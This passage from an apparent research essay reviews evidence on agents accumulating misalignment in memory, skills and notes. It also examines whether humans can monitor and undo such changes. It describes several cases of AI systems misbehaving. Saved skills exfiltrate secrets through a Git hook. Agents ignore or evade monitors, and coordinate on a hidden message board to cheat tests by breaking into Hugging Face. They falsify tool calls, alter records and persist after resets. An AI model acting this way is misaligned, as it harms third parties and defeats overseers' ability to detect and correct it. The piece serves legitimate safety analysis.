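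Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, followed individual procedures from the task where an agent saved them to the task where they did harm. They wiped everything between tasks except the agent's library of saved skills. In one example, a user asks for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when someone works with a code repository, to send local configuration files, which often hold secrets, to an outside address. The agent saves the hook as the team's standard. Much later, a new session asks only for the standard hooks, and the agent installs the one that sends out the files, whereas the same request is safe without the saved skill.

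The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent software and skill-learning method, all on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 went on to cause harm in a new session of harmless tasks. Half of the 18 learning tasks were malicious by design, far more than most agents would meet. The model made the original mistake by going along with malicious requests, and the saved skills led it to repeat that mistake for people who had asked for nothing wrong. Adding checks when the agent saves and retrieves skills cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0% on one platform, with no change to the weights.

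### Misalignment induced by examples in context

The evidence so far concerns behaviour fairly close to the subject of the notes, but a new aim would also affect behaviour further from it. Researchers had found that training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which they call emergent misalignment. Afonin and co-authors then reported that a few bad examples in the context can have the same effect without any training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested when this happens.

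Researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial advice and asked it 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. When the advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, followed by a space for the next one, the share of misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher than when the same advice appeared as documents to consult. For reckless advice on extreme sports, the gap was 31.6 points. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The effect remained when the researchers dropped every question about money, physical risk or medicine. Asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model that saw the bad advice as its own earlier answers recommended cutting off the user's social support.

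Further controls showed that the model gave misaligned answers only when the documents contained bad behaviour and an instruction told it to continue in the same style. With both, 68.0% of answers were misaligned. Without the instruction, none were, and the instruction had no effect when the documents contained safe advice of the same length.

This is the broadest change in any of the experiments, and the one the context is most likely to have created. But Gemini gave misaligned answers only when the text looked like behaviour to continue. A system message marking the text as untrusted evidence cut the rate of misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero in 105 trials of each attack. A stable new aim should be harder to switch off, so it seems likelier that the weights contain the ability to play a reckless adviser and the examples bring it out, although Liu and colleagues say their evidence does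 not identify an internal mechanism.

The effect also depends heavily on the model. It did not appear in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, and was weak in Kimi K2.5. Grok 4.1 was susceptible when the bad advice appeared as its own past answers, but largely resisted it when it appeared as tool output. More bad examples did not always strengthen the effect. In Gemini, the financial effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened with more, because the model began to refuse.

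The way an agent's notes are presented therefore matters as well as their content. Replaying old transcripts as the agent's own conduct encourages it to continue them, while labelling them as records to consult does not. The coding agent's line about editing tests would probably be more dangerous in a replayed session than as an entry in a file, though nobody appears to have compared the two directly.

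### How much support Christiano's hope receives

The evidence for new misalignment in the broad sense is fairly strong. Harmless experience makes agents more likely to do harm, even with weights fixed and length controlled. But in almost every experiment, the external layer revealed or amplified something the model would already do, and none showed an agent acquiring an aim that it then protects. The closest cases are the agents that worked for ratings and the Gemini model that turned reckless.

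That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these tests use a frozen memory and score one response or one short task. An agent trying to preserve a newly adopted aim would have to write to its notes over many sessions before anyone could observe this. The swapped histories and length controls can separate e from w, and the read-only snapshots can show whether harm grows, but none of them gives an agent the chance to protect an aim stored in its notes.

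The results also do not refute Christiano's hope, which concerns models that are aligned to begin with. A model that carries out 17% of harmful web requests with an empty memory is not a fair test of that hope. Qwen3-Coder comes closer, since it refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it had any memory. After three rounds of ordinary coding, its refusal rate fell to 54.4%. Either the model was aligned at first and lost that alignment, or the high initial score measured something shallower than alignment. Soares would expect the second explanation. In either case, good behaviour with an empty memory was a poor predictor of behaviour once memory had accumulated.

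Better training seems to help. The newer models hardly drift under pressure that made earlier models drift, and several show no misalignment from bad examples. The evidence on capability alone is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the least as its memory grew, but in the experiments with reflection the more capable models found the dishonest solution sooner, and of the seven models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most easily swayed by past ratings.

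Soares predicts that growing capability will wear away trained habits of caution and make a system resist correction. The agents here do become less cautious, but they mostly fail by following a user's request or an old note when they should refuse, which is closer to excessive compliance than to resistance. The agents that ignored a change of goal are a partial exception, though inertia explains their behaviour well enough.

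These changes came with small gains in capability. The agents acquired some coding strategies, a few retrieved memories or a library of routine skills, but nothing that let them master a field outside their training. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its agents more than these methods did and also produced one that disabled the check on its honesty, but its designers studied performance and did not measure how alignment changed. The obvious next experiment is to run standard alignment tests on every agent in an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, with each agent's notes and code intact, and plot misbehaviour against capability. A smooth rise in misbehaviour would suggest that the alignment losses seen so far continue as agents improve. A long flat stretch would reassure most people, but not Soares, who expects systems to look well behaved until the sharp left turn.

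## Whether people can read the external layer and undo its changes in time

The argument from reversibility assumes that people can find a bad change in an agent's notes, code or messages and reverse it before it does harm. Four conditions must hold. Something must record the content, a person or an automated monitor must understand it, the content must actually drive what the agent does, and someone must act before the harm happens. If each condition holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones hold, people prevent the harm in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴).

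The coding agent's note about editing tests easily passes the first two steps because it is one line of plain English in a file. It may still fail the third step if the agent would edit tests even without the note, and the fourth if the owners open the file only once a month. The evidence on these steps differs between reasoning text, stored notes, code, and messages between agents, and results for one don't carry over to the others.

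### Reasoning text

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it acts or answers. This text is part of the external layer because the model reads it as input at every later step. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Tomek Korbak and colleagues explain why hard tasks should require the model to reason in this text.

Nearly all leading models use the Transformer, a network design with a fixed stack of layers. Information passes up the stack once for each fragment of text the model writes. A result from the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down and reads it again. Suppose a network has 100 layers and performs one step of reasoning per layer. To solve a problem that needs 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, it has to pass intermediate results through the written text at least nine times.

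Korbak and colleagues conclude that models must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand it by default. The second claim has weaker support than the first. It depends on models having learned language from human writing and therefore tending to use words in their ordinary senses, but nothing in the architecture prevents a model from giving words other meanings.

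The argument also applies only to tasks that need long reasoning. On easier tasks, a monitor depends on the model's tendency to think out loud when it doesn't have to. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the worst harms, such as sabotage that requires planning and avoiding detection, to need long reasoning, but they leave the question open. Even on a hard task, the model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning.

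When the text does contain the reasoning, it may reveal intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, because developers who reward only the final result put no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tests. Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity to monitor models fragile. Much more reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from readable English, and rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable could make it less honest. Training on the final answers could have a similar effect indirectly, since the same weights produce both the answers and the reasoning. New architectures might remove the need to write anything down.

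Anthropic tested the third step, whether the text reveals what drove an answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, they trained models in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to choose the rewarded answer over 99% of the time, but in five of the settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

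Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so these experiments don't test the claim about hard tasks. Korbak and colleagues make this criticism of faithfulness tests in general. The low rates do show that on an easy task, a chain of thought that reveals no bad motives is poor evidence that the model has none.

Later results are more mixed. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models acknowledged such influences significantly more often than ordinary models did. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on open-weight reasoning models. The study had predicted that hints exposing the grader would be among the least acknowledged, but the models acknowledged 77.7% of them, along with 79.4% of the hints that involved unethical information. They acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. This pattern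 would help a monitor that looks for misconduct, but it may not hold for every model. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude acknowledged the unethical hints only 41% of the time and R1 only 19%.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) helps separate two ways a monitor can fail by scoring a chain of thought on legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (how much of the reasoning behind the answer it contains). A chain of thought that omits a hint the model used can be easy to follow and still have poor coverage. Better reading tools would help a monitor understand the text but would not recover the reasoning it omits.

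The most recent evidence comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Christiano's supporters can therefore take less reassurance from OpenAI's earlier finding that models struggle to control their written reasoning. According to the model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decrease in monitorability is "substantial" and appears across most lengths of output. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

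OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the argument that hard tasks force models to reason visibly. OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

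These two findings are hard to interpret together. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and on how often the monitor notices. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the monitor noticed 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and 60% of Astra's. Half as many flags would then mean

0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75

so the true rate would have fallen by a quarter instead of a half. Monitors that also examine actions would depend less on the chain of thought, and the improvement in Astra's alignment may well be real. But as reasoning becomes less revealing, a falling count of flags becomes weaker evidence.

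### Stored notes and code

Stored notes have an advantage over reasoning text at the first step, because an agent can use a note later only if something has kept it. They also allow a better test of the third step, since the owners can run the agent with and without a suspect note. Korbak and colleagues suggest a similar test for chains of thought, altering the text and checking whether the answer changes.

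Understanding the external layer is the harder step, because a note can be in clear English and still not reveal its effect. In Mao and colleagues' study, for example, a reviewer could not tell from the label "standard" that the Git hook sent out secret files. With the password leaks that Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured, a reviewer could approve every added line of routine text and still miss the danger, because no single line causes it.

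Code is more exact than a note because a script performs the same operations however a model interprets its description. Version control stores every change to a program, so a reviewer can see exactly which lines an agent added or removed. The agent that disabled its own honesty check in the Darwin Gödel Machine left such a record, but a reviewer still had to work out what the deleted lines did. Tests can help with this, unless the agent can also edit them.

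Notes can also become messages without anyone intending it. While investigating an incident in July 2026, OpenAI found that agents in training had written notes into shared systems, often as external memory. Other agents came across these notes, inferred that they were not alone and began using the same systems to collaborate.

### Messages between agents

The July incident is the largest known case of agents building an external layer of their own. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent tries to exploit a known security flaw in a program. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. Most of those involved in the incident ran on a very persistent research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared repository of software packages.

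The evaluation group METR later investigated with help from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

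The agents' main aim was to cheat on their tests. Many had tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they got their answers, and they hoped to find details of this scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI's set-up had no such check, and an answer they had already worked out by other means would have passed.

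The board shows accumulation outside the weights more clearly than most of the benchmarks do. One agent with little of its budget left sent its research notes to another that had the same task and much more time. The second agent then assigned work to many others. Within days, the agents had created personal mailboxes, signatures to prevent impersonation, and conventions for sharing files and reserving equipment. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, but they caution that the difficulty of these milestones is hard to judge.

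The messages also appear to have driven the agents' behaviour. When one agent posted a working method for reading files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the one coordinating agent. The timing is strong evidence that the messages had an effect, but the investigators couldn't measure how far each agent would have gone alone. OpenAI had withdrawn the research model from use, so they couldn't rerun the agents without the board.

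### What the record showed afterwards

Much of the activity left readable traces. OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them pieces of files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. These records let them match messages to the agents that wrote them, reconstruct the order of events and follow how an idea such as the mailbox spread.

They could also study the agents' motives, which would have been hard to infer from actions alone. An automated analysis of transcripts from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer. Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one wrote that its user had not authorized access to Hugging Face's systems. One agent refused to take part and another refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but such concerns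 rarely stopped an agent.

The agents tried hard to alter the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI avoids training on chains of thought, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned from this that scorers don't look there. Their reasoning may therefore stay candid only as long as developers continue not to train on it, as Korbak and colleagues warned.

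The record has several weaknesses that limit what it can establish. Agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts it supplied, unless OpenAI means a different set of logs.

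The messages were also hard to understand. An early one read "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA" after the name of a task. It makes sense only to someone who knows that the program threw away the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit. Other agents with the same weights and similar tasks usually understood such messages at once, but the investigators often didn't. They identified 5,855 files on the board and decoded 4,489, but ran or inspected far fewer.

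The number of messages made this worse. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 525 hours to read the roughly 63,000 that were not files. The board's first three hours produced 1,188 of these, almost ten hours of reading at that pace, so even three people reading without a break would have fallen behind.

The three investigators had six days, and they delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had described a malicious change deceptively. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them. Using AI to read the external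 layer solves the problem of volume only if the weights of the model doing the reading are trustworthy.

### What people noticed at the time

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the activity weeks before the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Leave messages for one another during training and reach the internet | Around 26 May, an OpenAI team observes messages and forbidden internet access |
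| 26–27 June | Gain administrator access to the shared repository | An alert leads responders to the evaluation and its message board; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overload the repository until it fails | Responders discover the intrusion and rebuild the repository |
| 7–8 July | Set up new message boards | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
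| 16–20 July | Break further into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face discloses the attack on 16 July; OpenAI connects it with its agents on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. The June alert is the most informative about the four steps. The activity was recorded, and responders understood it well enough to identify an improvised message board, but nobody stopped the run. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know in early July that the board existed or understand why it mattered.

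Readable reasoning did not help much either, because few people or monitors were reading it. OpenAI had monitored chains of thought mainly when staff used its coding agents, and less often in research runs like this one. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents were so explicit in their reasoning, though OpenAI is judging its own system with hindsight about what to look for.

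Under the company's new targets, a monitor should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 11 July, an agent obtained the first confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38. Credentials from the company's systems were on the message board at 05:04, and agents first ran their own commands on its servers at 16:07. A full-hour response starting at 04:38 would have paused the activity at 05:38, too late to keep the credentials off the board but more than ten hours before agents ran the commands.

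The agents then moved faster. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of one server to having administrative access across several groups of machines. A prompt human decision would still have been fast enough for most of this incident. OpenAI now says safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Automatic stopping matters more for harms that take minutes.

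### What deletion restores

OpenAI's rebuild of the repository on 6 July was an unplanned test of whether people can undo agents' changes. The rebuild erased every message on the earlier board, and OpenAI closed the weaknesses that agents had used. On 8 July, agents found another way to leave messages in the same repository and started doing so again.

The research model had been in training while the earlier board and unintended internet access existed, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. A habit that began with notes in the external layer had become part of the weights, so erasing the notes would not remove it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's critic had made a similar prediction, that a model would work out the same plan again in the same circumstances. The circumstances had hardly changed, since the agents again had impossible tasks and a shared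 repository.

Undoing changes also requires restoring every part of the external layer. When an agent's sandbox reset itself, the agent's memory returned to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. Some agents apparently backed up their notes on the board so that a reset would not erase them.

Leftover copies can also help a different model. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in readable parts of the repository, and used them to regain administrator access. In the notation, this was (w′, eₜ). OpenAI had to search many places for such remnants. On 20 July alone, responders disabled 311 repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and OpenAI began to rebuild the compromised systems from scratch.

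Reverting code is most reliable before anyone else has used it. Agents proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but it was closed without being merged, so it never reached the company's products. Agents also replaced a package in OpenAI's own repository with an altered version. Anyone who had installed the altered version would still have had a copy after it was removed from the repository, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other work had loaded it.

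Taking away an agent's tools stops it from using them, but can also prompt it to look for others. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings particularly often when they lacked tools or internet access they expected to have. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' credentials, one agent reported the loss to the board and another decided to wait. An agent with an expired token for a different service considered making a new one. Owners who withdraw a tool therefore need to limit what else the agent can reach, and perhaps give it a way to report that the task has become impossible.

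None of these measures undoes effects outside the system. The agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and put some of its private data on public pages. Hugging Face could make the stolen credentials useless by replacing them, and people could take down the pages, but nobody could rule out that someone had copied the data in the meantime. The record of an agent's actions helps with this kind of damage only by showing whom to warn.

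Shutting down the model is the last resort, and it took longer than deleting the messages. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models and locked away the weights. Staff then found another version from the same family still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the weights and the computers they ran on.

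A developer that publishes its weights gives up the ability to inspect or delete the scaffolds and notes that other people combine with them. Suppose 1,000 groups run such scaffolds and someone discovers a serious flaw. If each group independently had a 99% chance of removing it, the chance that at least one would keep it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. How much this matters depends on the harm that one group's agents could do. A misconfigured office assistant could do little, but the sharp left turn argument concerns systems that might cause a catastrophe even if only one group ran them.

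### Memory and reasoning outside readable language

Text is a narrow channel for a model's intermediate results, which gives developers a reason to let models think in something other than words. A fragment of text chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits. An internal state of 10,000 16-bit numbers can hold 160,000 bits, though much of that capacity may go unused.

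A looped Transformer can get around the channel by sending information through the same layers several times before it writes anything. If the 100-layer network from the earlier example runs through its layers four times for each fragment, it can take 400 steps between fragments, and the 1,000-step problem needs to pass through the text only twice instead of nine times. Other designs described by Korbak and colleagues reason in a continuous internal space and might not need to write any of their reasoning in words.

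Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra had alarmed several safety experts, who feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. They were not necessarily claiming that it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor, so it may not have caused the decrease OpenAI measured. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorable reasoning. He pointed out that others might go further even if OpenAI did not.

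OpenAI says that preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, says it is very likely that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will no longer do what developers now use it for. Korbak and colleagues had proposed that developers treat monitorability as one of the factors in deciding whether to train or release a model. If it declines during training, for example, they could go back to an earlier version of the weights. That would keep the model's reasoning readable but leave the model somewhat less capable, which a company that fears its competitors may not accept.

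There is less evidence of unreadable memory. Examples include MemVerse's neural components and the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter harness preserves. Redwood Research's unreadable memory bank is still hypothetical. The agents on the message board mostly shared compressed files, but in ordinary formats that the investigators could usually open.

Companies also have a practical reason to keep an agent's stored memory in text, because they want to preserve what it has learned when they replace the model. A new model can read the old one's notes in English, but it probably can't use a memory made of the old network's internal numbers without some translation or retraining. This reason doesn't apply to a chain of thought, which only the model that writes it needs to use. Notes may therefore remain readable for longer than the reasoning that produced them, and an overseer could find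 a lesson in the file without being able to learn why the agent wrote it.
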